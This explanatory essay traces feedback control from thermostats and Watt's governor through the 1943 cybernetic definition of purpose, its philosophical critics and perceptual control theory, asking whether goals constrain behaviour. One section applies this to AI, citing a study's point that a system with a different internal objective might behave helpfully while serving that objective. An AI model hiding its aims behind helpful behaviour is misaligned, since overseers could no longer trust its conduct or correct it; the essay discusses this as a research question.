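# Feedback control and setpoints as models of how goals constrain behaviour

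## Feedback loops and the question about goals

Feedback control regulates a quantity by measuring it and using the measurement to adjust whatever affects it. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a house this way, and cruise control regulates the speed of a car. The body also uses feedback to regulate blood sugar. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, describe how the pancreas releases the hormone insulin when glucose rises and glucagon when it falls, which keeps the concentration near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. Feedback devices are much older than the theory. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, traces them to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC, which worked much like a modern toilet tank. James Watt's governor of 1788 used a pair of spinning metal balls to reduce the steam supply when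 an engine ran too fast.

Each of these devices behaves as though it had a goal. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that purposeful behaviour, in animals as well as machines, is behaviour under negative feedback, in which a system's output acts back on its input to reduce a deviation. Their proposal helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It left open whether a goal itself limits and directs what happens inside the system pursuing it, or whether "goal" is only a convenient name for ordinary causes that happen to form a loop. Philosophers still dispute this, and researchers now ask much the same question about AI systems. A heated room is a better place to begin, because every part of it can be inspected.

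### The parts of the loop

In a room with an electric heater and a thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius, the room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the system keeps near a particular value. That value, 20 degrees, is the setpoint, or reference. A thermometer inside the thermostat is the sensor. Another part, the comparator, subtracts the sensed temperature from the setpoint to get the error, which is 2 degrees when the sensor reads 18. The size of the error determines how much heat the heater delivers, and this heat is the system's output. Any other influence on the temperature, such as cold air outside, an open window or a crowd of guests, is a disturbance. The output warms the room, which changes the sensor's reading and therefore the error, so the system forms a closed loop.

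A thermostat's feedback loop responds to the temperature at its sensor, so it controls the temperature people care about only as far as the two agree. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a thermostat near a roaring fireplace, where the living room is at the chosen temperature while someone working in the study is uncomfortably cold. The chapter also includes a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated.

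Heaters also differ in how they respond to an error. The furnace in the textbook chapter is either fully on or off. When the outside air is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and the thermostat setting rises from 55 to 65 at 6 a.m., the furnace runs until the house is slightly above 65, shuts off, and restarts when the house cools slightly below 65, so the temperature cycles around the setpoint. Åström and Murray call this on-off control and attribute the cycling to overreaction, since a small change in the error can switch the heater between fully off and fully on. Under proportional control, the heater's output is proportional to the error, and the constant of proportionality is called the gain.

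### The steady state in numbers

A little algebra shows what proportional control achieves. Let *q* be the temperature of the room, *r* the setpoint and *G* the gain. Let *d* be the disturbance, expressed as the temperature at which the room would settle with the heater off, and let *o* be the output, expressed as the number of degrees by which the heater warms the room. Two relations then hold once everything has settled:

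*o* = *G*(*r* − *q*)

*q* = *o* + *d*

The first describes the thermostat and heater, the second the room. Putting the first into the second gives *q* = *G*(*r* − *q*) + *d*. Collecting the terms in *q* on one side gives (1 + *G*)*q* = *Gr* + *d*, and so

*q* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)

Suppose the gain is 30, so each degree of error brings enough heat to make the room 30 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. Because the output is expressed in degrees of room temperature, 30 is also the loop gain, which measures how strongly the system opposes a deviation after one trip round the loop. If the unheated room would be at 5 degrees, the heated room settles at (30 × 20 + 5)/31, or about 19.5 degrees. If the unheated room would be at −5, the heated room settles at 595/31, or about 19.2. A 10-degree drop in the unheated temperature therefore lowers the heated temperature by only about 0.3 degrees.

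A heater on a timer, by contrast, runs for the same hours each day whatever the room's temperature. Engineers call this an open-loop system because the result does not feed back to the heater. Suppose someone has set the timer so that the heater warms the room by 15 degrees on average, which is exactly right for the first of the two days.

| Room temperature with no heating | Heater on a timer | Heater with a thermostat | Error left by the thermostat |
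|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 10.0 | 19.2 | 0.8 |

When the outside temperature changes, the room on the timer changes by the same amount, while the room with the thermostat changes by 1/31 as much. Feedback also reduces the effect of faults in the heater. If the heater loses a tenth of its power with age, the room on the timer drops from 20 degrees to 18.5, while the room with the thermostat drops by about 0.05 degrees.

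The timer does slightly better, however, on the one day for which its owner adjusted it. The same pattern appears in the textbook chapter's example of a simplified cruise control with a desired speed of 65 miles per hour. Without feedback, a hill with a 1 per cent gradient slows the car by 5 miles per hour. With feedback and a loop gain of 100, that drop shrinks by a factor of 101, to about 0.05 miles per hour, but the car now runs at about 64.4 miles per hour even on level ground.

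This error remains because a proportional controller supplies heat only in proportion to the error. If the error were zero, the heater would supply no heat, and the room would cool until an error appeared. In the heated room, the remaining error equals (*r* − *d*)/(1 + *G*), which is the warming the room needs divided by 31. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, makes the equivalent point about Watt's governor. Engine speed sets the angle of the governor's arms, and the angle sets the steam supply, so the governor can admit different amounts of steam for different loads only if the speed differs a little too. A controller that also responds to the accumulated error, which engineers call integral control, can remove the remaining error.

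A higher gain would also shrink the error. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive an equation of the same form for control by living organisms and consider its two extremes. At zero gain, the disturbance alone determines the result, so in the heated room *q* equals *d*. At infinite gain, the disturbance has no effect and the sensed value matches the reference exactly. Real systems cannot reach infinite gain. The equation describes only the room's final steady state, and heat takes time to spread, so a very strong response to an old reading can overshoot and set off growing swings. Too much gain also makes a public-address system squeal, as sound loops from loudspeaker to microphone and back.

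The heater's capacity sets another limit. If it can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than outside, then on the −5 day the room can't get above 15, however high the dial is set.

### Two views of what the goal does

Most people would say that a room stays near 20 degrees on cold and mild days alike because the thermostat's setpoint is 20. Yet the events that keep it there include no step at which a goal intervenes. Cold air cools the thermometer, the thermometer's state changes a current, the current changes the heater's output, and the heater warms the air.

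The circular path makes it hard to say which part is in charge. *The Engineering of Purpose* illustrates this with a toilet tank. The open valve admits water, the water lifts a float, and the float closes the valve, so one can fairly say that the valve turns itself off. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes*, Glanville (1982) observes that a thermostat controls a heating system, but the room's temperature, which is partly a product of the heating, makes the thermostat switch. For Glanville, which of them counts as the controller depends on a point of view. Åström and Murray note that step-by-step reasoning about cause and effect becomes circular when two systems influence each other, so an engineer has to analyse the system as a whole. This advice is about method and leaves open whether the whole does anything that the parts do not.

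According to the constraint view, it does. A goal is a feature of the whole system that limits and directs lower-level processes, roughly as a river's banks direct the water without pushing it along. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave an early general statement of this view in 1974, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation* reproduces: lower-level processes are "restrained by and act in conformity to the laws of the higher level". The cosmologist George Ellis, in *Top-down causation and emergence*, applies the idea to feedback, using a room thermostat as an example. Starting conditions determine the outcome in many physical systems, but Ellis argues that in a feedback system the goal determines it, and that the whole purpose of the arrangement is to make the starting conditions irrelevant. The heated room fits this description well, since its equation has no term for the room's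 starting temperature. Raising the setpoint by one degree raises the final temperature by 0.97 of a degree, while raising the disturbance by one degree raises it by only 0.03. For Ellis, the goal is a higher-level entity with causal influence of its own, and a different goal would produce different events among the parts below.

The deflationary view holds that a goal-directed system contains only ordinary causes arranged in a loop. It draws on Craver and Bechtel (2007), who argue in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that causes operate only between things at the same level. A whole does not act on its own parts, because it consists of those parts and their organisation, and a cause has to be distinct from its effect. In one of their examples, a man named Hal begins a game of tennis and his muscle cells start to use more glucose. Nerve signals make the muscles contract, the contraction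 uses up the cells' ready supply of energy, and the by-products speed up the breakdown of glucose. The nerve signals are already part of playing tennis, so the game as a whole is not an additional cause of the change in the cells. Craver and Bechtel add that feedback loops among the parts introduce nothing mysterious. On this account, turning the thermostat's dial alters one physical component, which alters the next, and "the room has a goal of 20 degrees" is a useful summary of how the components fit together.

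Both sides accept the equation and agree that the dial makes a difference. Neither thinks that the room's future warmth causes the heater to switch on, an idea that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already set aside. They disagree about whether "because the goal is 20" identifies something that shapes the currents and the heat, or describes them as a whole.

### What turns on the answer for AI systems

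Either view will do for a thermostat's owner. The choice matters more for an AI system that people describe as pursuing a goal, because they often rely on that description to predict what the system will do next. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats the questions of whether a system pursues goals, and which ones, as basic to explaining, predicting and governing advanced AI. It also warns that good performance is becoming a weaker sign of alignment, the agreement between a system's aims and those people intend for it. A system with a different internal objective might behave helpfully because doing so also serves that objective.

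If behaviour cannot settle which view is right, the obvious next step is to look inside the system, but what to look for depends on the view. Suppose a company instructs an AI agent to keep a website running. If the constraint view is right about this agent, the goal organises the processing beneath it, and an investigator has good reason to search for whatever plays the part of the setpoint. Finding it would let the investigator predict the agent's conduct in untested situations, much as knowing a thermostat's setting lets someone predict the temperature of a room on an unusually cold day. On the deflationary view, such predictions are still possible, but they rest entirely on facts about the parts, namely what the agent senses, how strongly it responds, and over what range the response holds. The range matters because a room can stay cold with the thermostat set to 20 if the heater has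 reached its limit.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides current research into behavioural methods, which infer goals from what a system does, and mechanistic methods, which look for goals in a model's internal states. The paper finds problems in interpreting both kinds of evidence, because behavioural measures depend on what the researcher has already assumed about goals and agents, and mechanistic measures depend on what the internal states mean, which researchers cannot determine from the measurements alone.

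The views also differ over how to correct a system that is heading the wrong way. If the goal directs the processes below it, replacing the goal should redirect them all, as turning the dial does. But if the company's instruction is one cause among many, the company has to rewrite it and then check how the rest of the loop responds, including any tendencies that training has built into the model.

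## Purpose defined as negative feedback in 1943, and the first objections

The idea that purpose is negative feedback came out of a failed weapons project. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers 2 kilometres in the 20 seconds a shell might take to reach it, so a gunner who aims directly at the aircraft will miss. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes how this work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one.

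Wiener and Bigelow had also noticed that a machine under negative feedback sometimes overshoots its target, overcorrects, and then misses by more each time. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness could make a patient reaching for a pencil overshoot and start to swing uncontrollably in the same way. In Wiener's recollection, quoted by Nahas (2025) in *Organisms as Agents*, Rosenblueth answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The match suggested that one description of behaviour might fit both machines and nervous systems. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) presented such a description in seven pages, with no equations.

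### Studying an object from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin the paper with what they call the behaviouristic method. An investigator picks out an object, treats it as separate from its surroundings, and examines only its output and how that output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. Behaviour is any change in the object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. They contrast this method with a "functional" one, by which they mean the study of an object's internal structure and organisation.

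An observer using the behaviouristic method to study the heated room would record the weather, the guests, the heat from the heater and the air temperature. The observer would not open the thermostat, and so would never find a dial or a comparator.

The restriction to behaviour allows the same terms to cover a torpedo and a cat, whose insides have little in common. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claims only a likeness in behaviour and acknowledges the internal differences. It points out that a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel, while a television receiver builds its picture by scanning, one signal after another, at about 20 million per second.

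### From any behaviour to predictive behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues divide behaviour into classes, then repeatedly subdivide the class that interests them. The first division is by energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown object behaves passively because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird also behaves passively, because the energy it controls remains in the air around it.

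"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The paper rejects the common view that all machines are purposeful. Makers design a roulette wheel to favour no result. They design a clock for a purpose, and it runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any particular final condition. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of the gun's own performance. The paper's example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism.

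The paper then divides purposeful behaviour according to whether it involves feedback, a word engineers used in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns as input, as in an amplifier that strengthens its own signal. The paper uses the narrower sense, in which the margin of error between an object and its goal controls the object's behaviour, and "signals from the goal" restrict outputs that would otherwise go past it. It reserves the word "teleological", which philosophers had long used for explanations in terms of ends, for purposeful behaviour controlled by this kind of feedback.

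"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a snake striking at a frog as an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. Another example is a machine set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light. Yet the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to rule out both examples. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses, since a signal from the frog only starts the snake's strike, whereas signals from a ship steer a torpedo throughout its run. This explains the snake but not the machine, which never receives a signal from its target and depends entirely on whoever aimed it.

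Continuous feedback is more effective, especially when the target moves, but it can fail if the corrections are too large. Suppose a machine is pointing 10 degrees to the left of a light, and each correction turns it by 0.8 times the angle it last measured. The remaining angle falls to 2 degrees and then to 0.4. If each correction is 2.2 times the measured angle, the machine swings from 10 degrees left to 12 degrees right, then to 14.4 degrees left, and eventually loses the light.

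Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a machine of this kind with a patient who has a damaged cerebellum. At rest the patient shows no obvious trouble. But when the patient is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The analogy was useful because it produced a hypothesis that physiologists could test. However, the hypothesis was about internal organisation, so testing it meant going beyond the behaviouristic method.

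The last division separates predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the cat's prediction first-order, because it concerns only the path of the mouse. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow is higher still. By this count, an anti-aircraft gunner needs at least second-order prediction. The senses also limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because it can smell only how near the source is. The paper suggests, speculatively, that other mammals may manage only low orders of prediction while humans are capable of quite high ones.

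Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledge that each division in their classification of behaviour picks out one interesting feature and that other classifications are possible. They want this one to place machines and animals on the same scale.

### Interpreted purposes and intrinsic ones

The word "interpreted" makes purpose depend on an observer. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues also described the torpedo as "intrinsically purposeful", which sounds like a fact about the torpedo that doesn't depend on an observer. They knew that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they defended it by appealing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the muscles follow without separate commands. An experimenter can make the same muscles contract by stimulating the motor area of the brain, but this does not set off a purpose. They concluded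 that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact.

This defence relies on evidence that their own method excludes. People know their voluntary purposes from awareness, and the difference between a willed movement and a stimulated one lies in what happens inside the brain, so the two arm movements might look exactly alike from outside. The argument may well show that human purposes are real, but it gives a behaviouristic observer no way to recognise them. The authors come close to saying so when they describe their definition as "operationally largely meaningless" and keep the concept because they find it useful.

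Part of the difficulty goes away if "intrinsically" is read more modestly, as describing where the corrections happen. A gun hits its target only if somebody aims it, whereas the torpedo aims itself on the way. An observer could check this by moving the ship and watching whether the torpedo turns.

The observer has to choose the goal. Near its end, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", so nobody can calculate the error until someone has decided which final state is the purpose. Nahas adds that the traditional contrast was between purposes that belong to a thing itself and purposes that it gets from a maker or user. A definition based on behaviour alone cannot separate the torpedo's own purpose from that of its makers, who wanted to sink ships. The philosopher Hans Jonas later made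 this complaint central to his criticism of cybernetics.

### Goals without causes

In the paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues say little about causation, and what they do say is hard to interpret. They observe that teleology had a bad reputation mainly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. They drop that idea and go further, writing that purposefulness as they define it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They add that teleology and causality share only a time axis, and that teleology is opposed to non-teleology rather than to determinism.

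Nahas considers three readings of this. The authors may have been contrasting one-way causation with the circular causation of a feedback loop. They may have meant that talk of purpose describes behaviour usefully without explaining it. Or they may have thought that cause belongs to the study of internal organisation and purpose to the study of behaviour, so that asking whether a purpose causes anything confuses two kinds of inquiry.

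Nahas favours the third reading, and the text supports him. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ends by saying that causality implies a one-way "functional relationship" and that teleology is concerned with behaviour, and it uses "functional" for the study of internal organisation. The first reading also conflicts with the paper's classification of the snake's strike as purposeful, because the strike involves no feedback loop.

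Later accounts have often credited the authors with a causal theory. *The Engineering of Purpose*, for example, attributes to them the view that present causes with present effects, acting in a circle, explain purposeful behaviour. This goes beyond what they wrote, although it is a natural way to develop their proposal.

The paper therefore gives little support to either the constraint view or the deflationary view. Its remark that signals from the goal restrict an object's outputs comes closest to the constraint view. In the torpedo's case, however, these signals are ordinary physical events, such as sound waves from a ship, and the sound waves and the steering gear do the restricting. An advocate of the deflationary view could accept all of this, but the authors don't claim that ordinary causes are all there is, because they decline to discuss the matter.

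### Taylor's clock and the pursuing car

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he notes that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also complains that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they are related to each other in some way, and almost anything that happens leaves an object in some relation to something else.

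Taylor backed this up with examples. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January reaches a definite correlation in time with the start of the new year, so it would seem to count as purposeful. The roulette wheel, the 1943 paper's example of a purposeless machine, would become purposeful if someone attached a weight to it. Taylor also imagined a torpedo that a ship pulls by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. If something knocks the torpedo off course, the rope brings it back into line, and eventually it hits the ship. The torpedo even fits Taylor's paraphrase of negative feedback, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing.

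The stopped clock is the easiest of these objections to answer. If someone had wound the clock differently, it would have broken down at another time, and nothing in it would have corrected for the change. A torpedo still heads for the ship if it starts from a different place or the ship turns. Tugby (2024) explains in *Teleology* that cybernetic theorists came to define goals by this kind of adaptability, which an investigator can test for by placing a system in varied conditions. The reply works, but it amends the original definition, which includes a final condition but nothing about what would happen in other circumstances.

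The 1943 classification seems to exclude the towed torpedo at its first division, because the ship supplies the energy and the torpedo's behaviour is therefore passive. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this defence when they replied to Taylor later in 1950, without Bigelow. Nahas notes that they revised the classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour, with the weighted roulette wheel and the magnetic compass as examples. They accepted a consequence that Taylor had offered as absurd. If a compass needle can have a purpose even though the Earth's magnetic field does the work, it's hard to see why a torpedo on a rope can't. Since Rosenblueth and Wiener also held that purposefulness comes in degrees, they could have placed the wheel, the compass and the torpedo near the bottom of the scale. Ernest Nagel and Mark Bedau later took up the question of whether returning to one position is enough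 to put something on the scale at all.

In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also defended the behaviouristic method, insisting that a purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of the acting object's structure. Their main illustration, which *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. The car turns left when the man dodges left, whether a human being drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. They ask what important difference the kind of driver would make to the analysis.

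This is a good argument for describing both cars in the same way, but a weaker one for the claim that purpose consists in the behaviour, because Rosenblueth and Wiener supply the purpose before the analysis begins. If the driver had wanted to stop beside the man and return his wallet, the car might have moved in exactly the same way until the last few metres. With a human driver, there is a fact about which of these the driver intended, even if the car breaks down halfway. Taylor had complained in his first paper that it was difficult to identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes, and the car example does little to address this objection.

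Rosenblueth and Wiener had a better argument against defining a machine's goal by what its designer wanted. According to Tugby, they pointed out that a complex weapon might persistently and adaptably pursue targets that its designers never meant it to attack. The designers' intentions would then be a poor guide to what the weapon was doing, and neither could be defined by the other.

Rosenblueth and Wiener had also criticised Taylor for not stating his own view of purpose. In a rejoinder, he accepted the criticism and defined behaviour as purposeful when an agent desires some future state of affairs and behaves in a way that it believes will help bring that state about. By this definition, a torpedo has no purposes, however well it steers, because it has no desires. Agents can know their own purposes without observing their own behaviour, though an observer may have to infer them from it.

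This account deals easily with the wallet and with the driver whose car breaks down. It is less successful at excluding machines, because Taylor used "belief" very broadly. Taylor says that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. A belief that tacit is close to a readiness to act as though something were true, and the torpedo has such a readiness when it turns towards a noise. Taylor would need to add what the man has that the torpedo lacks. One candidate is the ability to put his belief into words or use it for some other purpose, such as advising a heavier friend where to sit. Cyberneticists could not simply adopt Taylor's account because, as Tugby points out, they hoped to explain purpose in terms that do not already contain it, and desire and intention may well contain it.

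### Targets that do not exist

Taylor's rejoinder also raised a difficulty that the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed in 1959. If feedback requires signals from the goal, a system whose goal doesn't exist can't receive any, so its behaviour isn't teleological by the 1943 definition. Yet people and animals often pursue things that aren't there. Tugby's example is scientists searching for a chemical element that doesn't exist.

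Nahas finds the problem before cybernetics, in a 1918 paper by Ralph Barton Perry, one of the Harvard philosophers with whom Wiener had studied. Perry observed that someone hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is no pin to find.

A slightly different problem arises when a goal exists but is not reached. Suppose a ship sends out a decoy, and a torpedo follows it and misses the ship. The signals that steered the torpedo came from the decoy, so under the 1943 definition the decoy was its goal and the torpedo succeeded. Most people would say the torpedo failed, because they are thinking of what it was for, or of what it would have done without the decoy, and the definition includes neither.

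The heated room does not fit the 1943 wording either, although thermostats later became the standard example of a machine with a goal. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is colder, nothing in the room is at 20 degrees, so no signal can come from the goal. The sensor measures the room's actual temperature, and the 20 comes from the dial. Rosenblueth and colleagues had torpedoes and prey in mind, where the goal can be seen or heard from a distance.

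Scheffler's other problem arises even when the target exists. Suppose a torpedo steers by sound and strikes a ship. Its final condition puts it in a definite correlation with the ship, the ship's propellers, the loudest noise in the area and its own destruction. Any of these might be the goal. When a system fails, its behaviour gives even less evidence of what the goal was. Tugby mentions a baby whose parents sleep through its crying, which might have been for milk, for play or for a cuddle. He adds that if patterns of behaviour alone make something a goal, and the behaviour fits several goals equally well, then there is no fact for observers to discover about which one is right.

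Experiments can narrow down the candidate goals. If the crew tows a noisemaker behind the ship and the torpedo turns towards it, "the loudest noise" fits the torpedo's behaviour better than "the ship". This suggests a general repair, which is to define a goal by what a system would do in other circumstances as well as by what it does. Tugby applies this to Scheffler's example of a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. The door never opens, but the dog would have gone out if it had, so getting out was the dog's goal.

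Tugby sets out an objection to the repair from the philosopher Lowell Nissen. Suppose the dog is trying to get out, but it is freezing outside. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay. One could add the condition that the dog's goal does not change, but then the definition of a goal uses the word "goal". Requiring "ideal" conditions is also circular, though less obviously, because saying which conditions are ideal for the dog requires knowing what it wants.

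Even a successful wording would leave open whether the goal explains the behaviour or the behaviour explains the goal. Most people would say the dog would leave because its goal is to get out, but cyberneticists need to say that getting out is its goal because it would leave. This objection has less force against machines. An engineer can explain why a torpedo would turn towards a noise by describing its microphones and rudder, without mentioning a goal, but has to look inside the torpedo to do so.

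### Moving the goal inside

Several later writers moved the goal inside the system. Tugby describes Fred Adams's 1979 proposal that a feedback system works from an internal representation of its target and needs no signals from the target itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial serves as this representation. *The Things We Do* gives the example of cruise control. Once the car reaches the desired speed, the driver presses the "set" button, and that speed becomes the system's goal. An internal reference signal of this kind is also central to William Powers's theory of behaviour.

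If the goal is an internal state, Scheffler's missing target is no longer a problem, because a system can have a goal that it cannot reach or even pursue. A thermostat can be set to 20 degrees in a room that will never reach 20. A torpedo with no ship in range still has the setting it would use to steer, but it has no sensed value to compare with that setting, and therefore no error to correct. The decoy case also becomes easier to describe, since the torpedo did what its mechanism was set to do and only the people who launched it failed to get what they wanted.

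Taylor's stopped clock also has no internal goal, because no part of it represents midnight on 1 January. The weighted roulette wheel, the towed torpedo and the compass have none either. The weight, the rope and the magnetic field push or pull them directly, and nothing compares a reading with a setting. Requiring an internal goal is therefore stricter than Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted in 1950, when they were willing to count the compass as purposeful.

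The torpedo's internal state narrows the choice among several goals but still leaves more than one possible. Suppose that the mechanism turns the rudder until the ship's noise is dead ahead, so that the setpoint is an angle of zero between the torpedo's heading and the noise. If the ship fled in a straight line at exactly the torpedo's speed, the angle could stay at zero indefinitely. The steering mechanism would have nothing to correct, although the torpedo would never reach the ship. The internal state therefore shows that the mechanism controls an angle, but not whether sinking the ship is also the torpedo's goal or only the result its makers expected when they chose that angle.

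Taylor's demand for belief and desire also remains, because a thermostat's dial position is not obviously a desire, and somebody else chose it. Tugby reports the objection that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything to itself, so saying that it represents something only compares it to a mind. Observers also still have to do some interpretation, though they now interpret a part as standing for the goal instead of interpreting a final condition as the goal.

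Locating the goal inside the system also lets the constraint view and the deflationary view disagree about something definite, the present state of one part of the system. But an investigator following the 1943 method cannot identify that part, because the method rules out looking inside the system.

### Whether feedback itself is there to be observed

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, remarks that the critics had attacked the behaviouristic assumptions and the word "teleological", but that both sides in these exchanges had accepted the concept of feedback on largely intuitive grounds. If purpose is defined by feedback, it matters whether an observer can identify feedback independently of how they choose to describe the system.

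The heated room shows that this is difficult from outside. Assume that the unheated room settles at the outdoor temperature *d*. With a setpoint of 20 and a gain of 30, the thermostat holds the room at (600 + *d*)/31 degrees. Now replace the thermostat with a device that has no indoor thermometer. It measures only the outdoor temperature, and warms the room by 30(20 − *d*)/31 degrees. Adding *d* to that gives the room's temperature:

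*d* + 30(20 − *d*)/31 = (600 + *d*)/31

The two rooms settle at the same temperature whatever the weather, but only the room with the thermostat has feedback. An observer who recorded only the weather and the indoor temperature could not tell the rooms apart.

Holding a party in each room would reveal the difference. If the guests' body heat would warm an unheated room by 3 degrees, the room with the thermostat warms by about 0.1 of a degree, while the room with the outdoor sensor warms by the full 3 degrees, because that sensor does not detect the guests' heat. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence of feedback, but the observer has to think of the right disturbance. No finite number of tests rules out a device without feedback that has enough extra sensors to compensate for every disturbance tried.

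Under the 1943 definitions, how much feedback a system shows also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If the object is the thermostat and heater, the air belongs to the surroundings, and the object's output comes back to it as input. If the object is the whole house, the air is part of it, and the loop lies entirely inside. The house's output is the heat that leaks out through the walls, and hardly any of that returns, so the house shows hardly any feedback.

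An engineer who opened the thermostat could settle some of this by tracing the path from the indoor thermometer to the heater and back through the air. But whether a system counts as a feedback loop would still depend partly on how it is described. A physicist can describe a weight hanging on a spring as a loop, because the weight's position determines the force on it and the force changes its position. To exclude the spring, a definition of feedback needs a further condition, such as a separate part that senses the deviation.

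## Perceptual control theory: behaviour as the control of what is sensed

William Powers built a theory of behaviour around the internal reference signal, which the 1943 definition of purpose had left out. He published a first version with two colleagues in 1960, and its supporters now call it perceptual control theory. According to the theory, people and animals act to keep what they sense close to values that arise inside them. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argues that cybernetics could have transformed psychology thirty years earlier, but psychologists missed the chance largely because they misread how a control system works.

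### Control of the input

In Powers's terms, a thermostat controls only the reading of its own thermometer, although in everyday speech we say it controls the heating. On the three days compared earlier, the heater warmed the room by between 5 and 24 degrees, while the reading changed by less than 1 degree. The heater's output has to vary to cancel the effect of the weather.

Powers blames the designers and users of control systems for the habit of saying that these systems control their outputs. The maker of a thermostat places and shields the sensor so that controlling its reading also produces the effect the householder wants. An animal has no user, and its actions can matter to it only through their effects on its own inputs. Powers therefore concludes that a natural control system can be organised only around those inputs. Any other effects of its actions are side effects, even if they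 interest an observer.

In a demonstration program from Powers and colleagues, a participant uses a mouse to trace a red rectangle with a white dot. The program distorts the link between mouse and dot so that the participant must move the mouse in an almost perfect circle. Participants have the impression that they are moving the mouse in a rectangle, even when they know they are not. They control the dot they see, and move their hands in whatever way that requires.

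### The reference in Wiener's diagram

In a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*, an arrow marked "input" enters from the left and meets a feedback arrow at a subtractor. The difference between the two drives the rest of the system, and an output arrow leaves on the right. Powers complains that life scientists naturally took "input" to mean a sensory stimulus, when the arrow carries the reference signal. Engineers draw the reference as an input because a person sets it from outside, for example by turning a dial. The senses belong at the point where the feedback path branches off from the output. The diagram does not show disturbances.

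This misreading treats a control system as a device that receives a stimulus and produces a response, which leaves out the system's purpose. Powers argues that in an organism, other internal processes set the reference. It can't be reached from outside, so observers can only infer it from the state in which the organism keeps its inputs. He writes that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

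Powers finds a related mistake in studies of people operating machines. Typically, a subject uses a control to hold a pointer next to a mark on a display, and the researchers label the gap between them "error" in their diagram. But the subject could choose to hold the pointer a fixed distance from the mark, as a helmsman might keep a compass reading a few degrees off the intended course to allow for magnetic deviation. The researcher would then see a steady error where the subject saw none, and could correct it only by stopping the experiment and persuading the subject to aim at the mark. Outsiders can therefore influence a person's reference only if the person cooperates, whereas they can change a thermostat's setting directly.

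Some psychologists had dismissed control theory as a mere analogy between people and machines. Powers replies that the machines were modelled on people. Engineers in the 1930s built automatic controllers to take over human jobs, such as adjusting a meter reading to keep a liquid at the right acidity, and they first had to work out what the human operator did. This is a good answer to the complaint about where the theory came from, but it doesn't show that a model of meter-watching also fits friendship or ambition.

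### Loops that set references for other loops

A spinal reflex, such as the knee jerk, automatically resists any disturbance of its input. Powers and colleagues ask how the brain can use the muscles if reflexes oppose every change in a limb's position. Their answer is that the brain changes the reflex's reference, which is simpler than turning the reflex off and on again. The new reference gives the reflex an error to correct, so the reflex itself moves the limb while still resisting other disturbances. Similarly, someone who wants a warmer room can turn up the thermostat. Adding a second heater would do little, because the thermostat would cut back the first.

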